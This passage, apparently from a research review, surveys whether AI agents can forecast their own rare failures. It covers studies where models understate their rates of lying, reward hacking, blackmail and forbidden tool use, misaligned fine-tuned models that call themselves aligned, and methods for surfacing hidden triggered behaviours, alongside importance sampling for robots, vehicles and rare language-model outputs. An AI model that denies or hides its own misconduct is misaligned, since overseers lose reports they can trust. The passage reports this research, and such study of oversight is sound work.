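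The formula also can't exceed 99%, so a failure probability calculated from it never falls below 1%. An operator could instead ask the model for the chance of failure. If the tens digit were certain to be 0, and the units digit were 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01, the formula would give 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. But the experiments don't show that such small differences in digit probabilities correspond to real differences in risk.

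Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tried another way to get less extreme answers. Models often chose the ends of the scale when asked for a single probability about an everyday situation. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them reduced the share of such answers by 7 to 39 percentage points in 15 model set-ups. This method could overestimate the probability of rare failures, where the truth is very close to zero. If four of five equally weighted estimates are 0% and the fifth is 5%, the average is 1%.

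### Tests in which failure was common

Failure was common in almost all of these experiments. Agents failed 65–78% of the time in Kaddour and colleagues' study, about 80% in Hathidara's ALFWorld tests before training, and 90% on the open conjectures. Overconfidence is easy to detect when failure is this common, but a model that understates a 65% failure rate by a factor of two or three wouldn't necessarily do the same for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

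A quiz in which models read values from pictures of charts is closer to the case of rare failure. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models 34 questions in three variants each, or 102 in total.

| Model | Actual failure rate | Average stated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.9% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.9% | 10.1% |
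| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 15.7% | 2.2% |

Four of the six models overstated their chance of failure, so not all models are overconfident. GPT-5.6-sol looks well calibrated, but it made only three mistakes, and a single grading error would change its failure rate by a third. Even if the 102 answers were independent, three mistakes would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.6% to 8.4%.

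No experiment here tests whether a model that estimates its chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 fails about that often. By the 3/n rule, such a test would need 30,000 tasks without a failure. The estimates alone would cost about $6,900 at $0.23 each, the cost of Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviews.

The failures in these studies were also mild. A patch that fails its tests wastes some time, whereas deleting a company's customer records does lasting damage. A model might judge the difficulty of a programming task well and still estimate the risk of such damage poorly, since an agent can destroy data even on an easy task, and failing at a hard one may do no harm.

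## Can a language model tell how often it will behave harmfully?

A language model can finish its task and still lie to the user, so an operator can't infer how often it will do harm from a good estimate of its chance of success. The operator could ask the model how often it would deceive someone, misuse a tool or give in to pressure. But developers train models to present themselves as helpful and harmless, and a model can repeat that description regardless of how it behaves. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models each stated a strong or absolute commitment to comply in every run, but failed to comply under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the models made this commitment every time, an operator couldn't use it to predict which runs would fail.

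### Comparing predicted and measured rates

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations of conduct such as lying under pressure, breaking company policy and blackmail in a fictional office. Each evaluation has several conditions. The sycophancy evaluation tests whether a model gives way to the user, and each of its conditions is an exam subject. The model answers 20 questions, and the user insists on a different answer to each. The measured rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. The model separately predicts how many times it would give way in 100 such situations.

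They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, which makes 12 set-ups. Their main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0. In the table, errors are in percentage points, and a negative bias means the predictions were too low.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation | Average error | Average bias |
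|---|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 25 | −19 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 27 | −7 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 | 23 | −9 |
| The model about AI agents in general, shown the items | 0.28 | 24 | −2 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the items | 0.35 | 22 | −8 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 18 | −1 |

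A correlation of 0.24 could reflect information specific to each model, or only general knowledge of how AI systems tend to behave. The question about capable AI agents in general helps separate these explanations because it uses the same items and changes only the subject. Answers to it predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as the model's answers about itself, and the difference was small enough to be chance. Each model's answers fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.27 respectively. The average of the other models' answers did better still, but this is weaker evidence because averaging removes noise.

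Showing a model a record of how often it behaved harmfully in other conditions raised the correlation between its predicted and actual rates from 0.04 to 0.19. A separate model that read the same record reached 0.28, so the useful information was in the record.

These results would be unsurprising if all models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing individual to know. That is nearly true of exam accuracy, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. But for breaking policy as an airline's customer-service agent, the share was about 97%, and models still predicted their own behaviour poorly. (On that test they saw only the opening of a long conversation, which makes prediction harder.)

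The controls don't rule out self-knowledge entirely. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for other models' behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with its own behaviour. Some of that correlation may come from reading the items well. They detected no improvement in the frontier models, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small one.

### The flattering shift

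Models predicted less misbehaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Across the six evaluations of misbehaviour, their predictions about themselves averaged 15 points lower when they were given a description and 9 points lower when they were shown the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, their predictions about themselves were higher, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers about themselves.

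This seems to be partly because models treat the two questions differently. A model asked about itself often states a policy, saying it would not do this, and answers 0%, but it is more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. Models can also deny misconduct more strongly when the question describes it more plainly. When the question spelled out that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75% to 0%. The experiments can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know its own rate of misconduct from one that withholds it.

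Asking a model about AI agents in general, rather than about itself, removes much of the self-flattering bias but doesn't make the typical prediction more accurate. For reward hacking, first-person predictions from a description were only 2 points too low on average, while the general ones were 31 points too high. Blandfort and Pawar call the general question with exact items the best-calibrated form. Its average bias is only −2 points, but this is partly because errors in opposite directions cancel, such as predictions 28 points too high for lying under pressure and 19 points too low for misusing tools. Its average error was 24 points, no better than that of the first-person version.

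### Training a model on its own record

Developers could try to teach a model how often it behaves in particular ways. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often each had answered "yes" to groups of questions about its behaviour. They then had the models predict how much more often they affirm a behaviour when that means answering "yes" rather than "no". On categories held out of training, fine-tuning raised the correlation between predicted and actual values from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma and from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama.

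But the same weights produce both the predictions and the behaviour, so training the predictions also changed the behaviour. The tendency moved by an average of 5 points in Gemma and 27 in Llama. After training, Qwen's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, but their table shows the opposite, with correlations of 0.74 for the old behaviour and 0.93 for the new. In either case, a developer has to measure the behaviour again after training, and may have to repeat both steps. The improvement in predictions also didn't carry over consistently to the original evaluations.

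### Models made harmful on purpose

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, February 2026) seems to give a much more hopeful answer. The study used *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes it harmful on unrelated subjects too. The researchers made five versions of each of three sizes of GPT-4.1, measured how harmful each version was, and had it rate itself, for example by choosing between "harmless" and "harmful". Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79.

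| Version (average of three sizes) | Measured harmfulness, 0 to 1 | Self-rated harmfulness, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Trained on wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then retrained on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then retrained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

This is compatible with the correlation of 0.04 because the two studies measured different things. Vaugrante and colleagues compared models with one another after training had changed some of them drastically. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a single model can predict in which situations it misbehaves more. A model might correctly report that it has become generally harmful but be unable to predict whether it lies more often about medicine or about money.

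The high correlation also depends heavily on the models with extreme scores. If we exclude the three original models and the three trained on wrong trivia answers, the published scores for the other nine give a rank correlation of only about 0.2. Nine models are too few for a precise figure, but the drop suggests that moderate differences are much harder for models to report than large ones. For example, the smallest retrained trivia model had a measured harmfulness of 0.60 but rated itself 0.17.

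Language models that often give harmful answers sometimes still describe themselves as aligned, so a monitor that relies on self-description can miss them. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned one in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time, although when given ten tries at each test question, they answered between 65% and 97% of the questions harmfully at least once.

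*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' stated willingness to take shortcuts with how often they cheated on impossible coding tasks, using models that nobody had deliberately made harmful. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, while others cheated often, but the stated rates didn't predict this difference. The evidence is weak because the study compared only five models and used different tasks for the two measurements.

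Even a high correlation or AUROC would not show that the numbers are calibrated. The scores from Vaugrante and colleagues are also not probabilities. A measured harmfulness of 0.71 is an average severity rating for the worst of ten responses to each prompt, and the self-rating describes a trait. Weckauff and colleagues instead had models predict the severity of their own answers. The predictions were too high for harmless answers and too low for harmful ones. Of these studies, only Blandfort and Pawar's compares predicted and measured frequencies on the same tasks.

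### Naming a hidden behaviour

A model's self-report can help testers decide what to look for, even if it doesn't include how often the model will behave harmfully. Kutsyk and Zieliński try to make a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). They record the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning data and subtract its activity on ordinary prompts. They then train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to keep this difference active while the model answers general questions about itself.

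The study tested eight fine-tuned models, seven of which had a hidden behaviour, such as replying in French when a rare string appeared. On average, 66% of questions led to at least one correct description in five tries, compared with 39% for an earlier adapter method. However, 29% of all responses described a distinctive behaviour that wasn't the right one, down from 59%.

The reports seem to reflect what the model has learned, as well as what was in its data. Partway through training on the French behaviour, the model still rarely showed it and gave a correct report for at most 8% of questions. Once it had largely learned the behaviour, it reported correctly for more than half.

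The method identifies the behaviour but not what triggers it, and reports that describe the behaviour correctly often include a made-up trigger. The method also doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs. A model that switches to French whenever its input contains a certain string might do so in one conversation in ten or one in a million, depending on how often users type that string.

### Once in a million conversations

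A model's overall rate of harmful behaviour, like a robot's rate of falls, depends on how often each situation comes up. Even a model that could correctly estimate its chance of misbehaving in every situation would need data on how common each one is. Its estimates would also have to be finer than whole percentages. By the 3/n rule, showing that the true rate is no higher than one in a million would take about 3 million conversations without an incident.

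The behaviours in these studies were far more common than catastrophic failures. Blandfort and Pawar used 20 questions per exam subject for sycophancy and eight runs per airline task, so the lowest nonzero rates they could record were about 5% for sycophancy and 12.5% for the airline tasks. They also left out nine combinations of model and evaluation in which the misbehaviour never occurred, because a correlation needs some variation. A prediction of 0% would have looked accurate in those cases, so including them would have reduced the amount by which models appeared to underestimate their misbehaviour.

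On the evaluation that includes blackmail, seven set-ups misbehaved about a third of the time but predicted almost 0%, even when shown the full scenario. The other five never misbehaved in 480 attempts each. If those five also predicted 0%, the average understatement across all twelve would be about 19 percentage points, rather than the 33 for the seven alone.

If a model admits to a behaviour, testers have a reason to look for it. The model's ranking of situations by how likely it is to misbehave might also help them choose where to start, although asking about AI agents in general seems to produce an equally good ranking. A denial is much less useful to testers. On PropensityBench, which tests whether an agent will use a forbidden tool under growing pressure, every model predicted 0% when asked about itself. Three of the 12 set-ups never used the tool, but the other nine used it about 42%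 of the time on average.

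## How can a failure predictor be learned and used when failures are scarce?

A developer who can't rely on a model's own forecasts can train a separate predictor on records of past failures. But if a robot falls on 1 delivery in 10,000, a million recorded deliveries contain only about 100 falls. A predictor that always outputs "no fall" would be right 99.99% of the time.

### Training on extra failures

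A neural network learns from small batches of examples. At this failure rate, a batch of 256 deliveries has a 97% chance of containing no falls, so nearly every update pushes the outputs towards zero. The few recorded falls also have to represent many different situations. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) is named for this combination of rare events and situations that take many variables to describe.

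Because failures are scarce, engineers increase their influence on training by repeating them, discarding most of the safe cases, or giving each failure more weight. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) warns that a network may overfit to repeated failures, that discarding safe cases loses information, and that such methods often cause many false alarms.

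Enrichment also inflates the predicted probabilities, but an engineer can undo this. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fall in situation x are

P(fall | x) / P(no fall | x) = [p(x | fall) / p(x | no fall)] × [P(fall) / P(no fall)].

The first factor is how much more common x is among deliveries that end in a fall than among the rest. The second is the odds of a fall in the whole population. Enrichment changes only the second, so the correction is

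true odds = predicted odds × (true base-rate odds / training base-rate odds).

Suppose half of the training cases are falls, but the true base rate is 1 in 10,000. The training odds are then 1, and the true odds are 1/9,999. An output of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99. Multiplying by the ratio of true odds to training odds gives corrected odds of 99/9,999, or about 0.0099, which is a probability of about 1%.

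| Output after balanced training | Corrected probability of a fall |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

The corrected risks for outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 differ ninefold, so the network would have to be accurate to the third or fourth decimal place for the correction to give reliable probabilities for outputs near 1.

The correction also assumes that the engineer kept a random sample of the safe cases. If they kept the near misses and discarded the uneventful deliveries, the first factor changes too. The engineer also needs to know the true base rate. If their figure is ten times too low, every small corrected probability will be about ten times too low.

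### Filtering out the easy cases

Bai and colleagues tried to reduce the imbalance in stages. They predicted whether a critical event, such as a fall, was about to happen in two simulated systems, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. Safe moments outnumbered critical ones by 12,600 to 1 for the lander and 15,600 to 1 for the walker.

A first network learns to score critical moments higher than safe ones, and the method discards moments that score below a threshold. For the lander, this removed 95% of the safe moments and kept 99% of the critical ones, leaving about 630 safe moments for each critical one. A second network then learns to classify the remaining moments. The last stage adjusts the second network by training it only on episodes that contain a critical event, a technique from Feng, Sun and colleagues' *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*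 (2023).

The full method recognized 99.2% of critical moments and 99.1% of safe ones for the lander, and 93.1% of critical moments and 91.7% of safe ones for the walker. But at the ratios of critical to safe moments in the training data, only about 1 alarm in 120 would be correct for the lander and 1 in 1,400 for the walker.

Bai and colleagues call the output a probability, but they report no measure of calibration, and the last stage makes good calibration unlikely. That stage uses only episodes that end in a critical event, so a network that fitted them perfectly would treat the event as certain and estimate only how soon it will come. The odds correction can't fix this, because the selection depends on the outcome of the whole episode.

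### Drawing dangerous situations more often

Testers can also use a predictor to measure the overall failure rate, through importance sampling. Suppose a robot falls only on wet stairs, which 1% of deliveries cross, and has a 1% chance of falling on each of those deliveries. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary test deliveries would include one fall on average.

Now suppose the testers run half of their 10,000 deliveries on wet stairs. They should expect 50 falls. Wet stairs are 50 times as common in the test as in normal use, so each fall there gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, which is again 1 in 10,000. Its relative standard error is about 14%, and ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 deliveries to match that.

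In general, if situation x has probability p(x) in normal use and q(x) in the test, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if test i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The difficulty is choosing q without already knowing where the failures are.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used weaker versions of an agent to learn where it was likely to fail. They studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid the walls of a racetrack. After training for about 300,000 episodes, the median humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Learning a predictor from that agent's own falls would have taken far more episodes than training the agent did.

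Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and those falls had already been recorded during training. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failure from the starting situation, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise was in the agent's actions. The network can learn from the earlier versions which starting poses are difficult and apply this to the final version. This works only if the earlier and final versions fail in related ways.

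They then used the predictor f to choose the tests:

1. Draw a starting situation x from the normal distribution.
2. Accept it with probability f(x)^α. Otherwise draw again. This is cheap because it doesn't require running the agent.
3. Run the agent from x. If it fails, add 1/f(x)^α to a running total.
4. Divide the total by the number of runs, and multiply by the average of f^α over a large number of ordinary situations.

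If f were exactly right, the best exponent would be α = ½. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p(x)² × risk(x) / q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √risk(x). A staircase with a 4% risk should therefore get twice as many tests as an equally common one with a 1% risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a larger α may work better if f overestimates risk, and a smaller α if f underestimates risk.

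The estimate is right on average even if the predictor is badly calibrated. Averaging over the tests gives

E[w c] = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × risk(x) = Σ p(x) × risk(x),

which is the true failure rate. The predictor affects only q, and q cancels. The one condition is that q(x) must be above zero wherever the agent can fail. Dividing every prediction by 100 doesn't even change which situations get tested, since q depends only on the relative size of the predictions. An f that would be useless for enforcing a 1% limit can therefore still produce an accurate overall rate.

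| Median number of episodes | Humanoid, ordinary sampling | Humanoid, with predictor | Driving, ordinary sampling | Driving, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 1,000 | 5 |

To find a failure, the tests in this table always ran the situation that the predictor rated most dangerous out of 10,000 random ones for the humanoid, or 1,000 for the car. Estimating the failure rate takes more episodes. For the humanoid, getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 with ordinary sampling. For the car, it took 750 with the predictor and 11,000 with ordinary sampling. Uesato and colleagues could check this against reference rates, which they had measured with 20 million ordinary episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for the car.

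The predictor reduced the testing needed to find a humanoid failure about 3,000-fold, but the testing needed to estimate the failure rate only 34-fold. The reduction was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first failure of any kind.

The method also helped choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training, 36 never fell during an ordinary test, so the test couldn't rank them. The version chosen with the predictor was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary sampling. Taking the latest version would not have worked well, because reliability didn't improve steadily during training.

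### Failures that the predictor misses

A predictor can be roughly right on average and still miss one kind of failure almost entirely. Suppose 1% of deliveries pass a glass door, and the robot also walks into the door on 1% of those. The true failure rate is now 2 in 10,000, half from wet stairs and half from glass doors. The predictor correctly gives wet stairs a 1% risk, but gives everything else, including glass doors, a risk of 1 in 100 million.

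With α = ½, about 9,100 of 10,000 tests take place on wet stairs and only about 9 at glass doors. The robot has a 91% chance of passing all the glass-door tests. If it does, the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. The testers would see about 91 falls and calculate a standard error of about 10%, so they would see no sign in their data that the estimate is too low.

In most of the remaining cases, the robot walks into a glass door once. That one failure has a weight of 11, a thousand times the weight of a fall on the stairs, and it raises the estimate to about 12 in 10,000. The average over many repetitions is exactly right, but a single run usually gives half the true rate and occasionally gives six times that rate. If the predictor gave glass doors a risk of exactly zero, every repetition would miss them.

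Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low in such cases. But they argue that predictors trained on weaker agents tend to overestimate risk, and their humanoid predictor also assigns higher risk to unfamiliar situations. They also suggest running an ordinary test alongside and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but if failures are very rare, the ordinary test won't find several, and the testers will have only the estimate that missed the glass doors.

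They also point out that their estimates would have varied greatly between tests if the predictor had missed an important type of failure. This is good evidence that it didn't in their two systems, where they repeated the test many times and knew the true failure rates. A company that can run only one test can't check its predictor this way.

### Putting a cap on the weights

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, always draw some of the tests from normal use. If a share a of the tests comes from the targeted distribution and the rest from the normal one, no weight can exceed

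W = 1/(1 − a).

With a = ½, the largest possible weight is 2. In the glass-door example, the chance of missing every glass-door failure falls from 91% to 58%, and a single such failure can no longer raise the estimate to six times the true rate.

The cap also makes it possible to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. With confidence 1 − β, the rate is at most

average + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

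where the average and the variance V are those of the weighted results from N tests. Dietrich and colleagues tried this on simulated cruise control, where the true failure rate was 0.85%, and the bound approached it faster than the bound from ordinary sampling did. For a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, their predictor missed some of the failures and the gain was small. After a million tests, the new bound was 1.38% and the ordinary one 1.43%, with a true rate of about 1.37%.

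These failures were about a hundred times as common as the robot's falls. The bound is less useful for very rare failures because its last term is about 8.6W/N at 95% confidence, even if no test ends in failure. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes at least 86,000 tests, compared with 30,000 ordinary tests under the 3/n rule. The new bound is worth using when targeted tests find enough failures to measure, but it is a poor choice for a system that hardly ever fails.

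### Long tasks and commercial trucks

In a long task, danger may depend less on the starting situation than on what happens along the way, such as a gust of wind or another driver's manoeuvre. Testers can make dangerous events more likely at every step, but they must then weight each step to correct for the change, and the weights multiply. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 1.1, the whole run has a weight of about 13,800, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a model to change these probabilities according to the current state. On four systems, this gave more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling and earlier importance-sampling methods.

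Finding failures is easier than measuring their rate, even in commercial software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a planner for self-driving trucks in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front. They added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With errors drawn at random, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning caused collisions in 95% of 300 runs, and a method that learns to generate varied dangerous errors caused nine collisions in another 300.

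The 95% doesn't mean that the truck is unsafe, because the adversary mostly repeated one pattern of errors that was far less likely to occur by chance than the errors behind the other nine collisions. Warner and colleagues didn't weight the results to estimate a failure rate, and they took the sizes of the position errors from a safety specification instead of measuring a real sensor. By the 3/n rule, their 2,000 random runs show a collision rate below 0.15% for this manoeuvre and these errors.

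### Predicting critical events in traffic

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, do aim to measure a crash rate. At each moment of a simulated drive, their method rates every possible manoeuvre of the surrounding vehicles by

probability of the manoeuvre × probability that it leads to a crash.

It picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the others drive normally. Changing only one vehicle, and only when a crash seems possible, helps keep the weights from becoming extreme.

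The second probability comes from a model of a human driver, used in place of the automated car. As with learning from a weaker agent, the problem is that an automated car may crash where a human wouldn't. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If the human-driver model predicts no risk in a situation, the traffic stays normal, so testers can still find a crash there, but no faster than with ordinary sampling.

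Near misses are another source of training data. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), they are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests, and training on both improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90%. That figure measures driving safety, not the accuracy of a risk estimate. If a predictor were trained to recognize both, its output would need correcting before it could be used as a crash probability. Dividing by a thousand would be right only if near misses were equally likely to become crashes in every situation.

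Papers on other recent predictors of critical events mostly report classification performance rather than whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model built from many decision trees reached an F1 score of 0.94, while the best hand-designed formula reached 0.35.

Robots provide even less data. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trains monitors on the internal activity of the networks that control robots. One monitor on a physical robot had an AUROC of 0.84, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.64 to 1.00. When trained on very few attempts, monitors for a controller called OpenVLA still reached a median AUROC between 0.86 and 1.00, while those on the physical robot reached only 0.70 and 0.60. The monitor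 by Römer and colleagues avoids this shortage because it needs only successful runs. It raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain, both at once.

### Checking simulated rates against real ones

Importance sampling recovers the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road. DNV, a company involved in Dietrich and colleagues' work, explains their method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* and says the guarantee holds only if the simulator is realistic and the mix of situations is right. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that a simulator more benign than reality creates false confidence.

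Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, built a simulation of human traffic from recordings, assuming that drivers' deviations from their expected acceleration follow a normal distribution. It produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles. At the real rate of about 2 per million miles, there should have been about 70. On average across their datasets, the normal distribution made deviations of more than five standard deviations about 70,000 times too rare.

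The second simulation used a distribution with a heavier tail and produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, which is much closer to the real rate. Judging from the published test statistic, however, that figure appears to rest on only about four crashes, so the simulation's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 8 per million miles. Chen and colleagues say that few traffic simulators get even the order of magnitude right without a later correction.

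An earlier simulator of a single roundabout, described in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), came closer, with 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres of simulated human driving compared with 1.21 in reality. Liu and colleagues also adjust how often their simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes match real statistics, so the agreement is partly built in. It also concerns human drivers, and a simulator could reproduce their crashes perfectly but still give the wrong rate for an automated car, for example if it left out the glare that blinds the car's cameras.

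Checks on automated vehicles themselves are harder to find. Chen and colleagues' heavier-tailed simulation estimated 1.3 crashes per million miles for automated cars, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 on real roads. But they simulated a statistical model of how such cars accelerate, not the software that drives them. *TeraSim* (2025) tested real planning software, the open-source Autoware, and estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The planner received the exact position of every other vehicle, so the estimate leaves out perception errors. The estimate is also compared with human drivers, not with Autoware's own record on the road.

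Researchers have compared simulated and real results more directly for robot arms, where failures are common. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) uses a world model, a network that generates video of the predicted results of a robot's actions. For six robot policies with 90 sessions each, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.98. That makes the model useful for ranking policies, but it doesn't show that the predicted rates are calibrated, and 90 sessions are too few to test predictions of rare failures.

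A world model could predict the right failure rate but the wrong kinds of failure, for example by showing a robot dropping cups that it would really have failed to grasp. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore compares the types of failure and the stages at which they happen. It also tests whether the world model reproduces drops in success rate that an ordinary simulator shows between pairs of similar conditions.

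## How accurately can very rare outputs of a language model be estimated?

A language model is easier to test than a robot because a tester can run it millions of times without breaking anything. But a million runs will almost certainly miss an output that occurs once in a billion. In 2024, Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probabilities of such rare outputs using far fewer runs than it would take to see one.

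### Tokens with a known probability

Their models read a string of tokens, give each of 48,262 possible next tokens a score called a *logit*, and output the token with the highest score. This involves no randomness, so the chance comes entirely from the input. If M(x) is the model's output for input x, the task is to estimate

q = P(M(x) = t),

where t is a target token and x comes from a stated distribution. Wu and Hilton used eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings, jumbled English words and fragments of Python code. Most of each input consists of tokens drawn independently of one another, so a tester can calculate the exact probability of any input.

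"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" found the true probabilities by running three small models, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution and counting the outputs. The targets were up to 256 tokens for each model and distribution, all with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use about 65,536 model runs. A token with a probability of 1 in 10 million has only a 0.7% chance of appearing in that many runs on random inputs, so ordinary sampling would nearly always estimate its probability as zero.

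### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the model output the target token, and weight each input by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the search distribution.

The simpler method, ITGIS, treats each position in the input separately:

1. Draw a batch of inputs and calculate how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the target's logit.
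2. Make the helpful tokens more likely at their positions.
3. Draw a new batch from this altered distribution, and repeat.
4. Average the weights of all the inputs drawn, counting those that don't produce the target as zero.

ITGIS misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens of the input match. The other method, MHIS, can find these because it repeatedly changes the input one token at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's logit.

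If neither search finds an input that produces the target, the estimate is exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu found that this happens often for the rarest tokens. In theory, importance sampling gives the right probability on average over many runs, but that doesn't make a single estimate of zero accurate.

The probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when an input that produces it is hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is infeasible, but the code's probability can be estimated at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the codes as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also looked for methods that use the model's internal workings and don't need to find a triggering input.

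### Recombining activations

Just before one of these models scores the tokens, it has turned the input into a list of 512 numbers, called an *activation*. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the activations for n random inputs and splits each into two parts. Part a lies along one direction, chosen because it leads most directly from the average activation to one that produces the target. Part b is everything else. QLD then combines every a with every b:

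estimate = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ produces t) / n².

QLD produces about 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 inputs. It helps most when both parts of the activation contribute equally to the output. In that case, about 10,000 inputs would be enough for a token with a probability of 1 in 100 million. If only one part matters, QLD needs about 100 million inputs, the same as ordinary sampling.

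QLD assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent, but the way it splits activations guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose each part is usually near zero but becomes very large, in a random direction, on 1 input in 1,000, and the two parts are never large on the same input. They are then uncorrelated. If the target output requires both to be large and positive, its true probability is zero, but QLD estimates (1/2,000)², or 1 in 4 million, because it pairs large values that never occur on the same input.

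Dependence can also cause underestimates. If the parts always become large on the same inputs but their directions are random and independent, the true probability is 1 in 4,000, and QLD still gives 1 in 4 million. In practice, Parulekar and Liu found that QLD mostly overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. They attribute this to the occasional extreme values typical of language-model activations.

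The table shows the typical factor by which estimates missed the true probability, calculated from the squared errors that Wu and Hilton report on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| ITGIS | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| MHIS | 6 | 6 | 5 |

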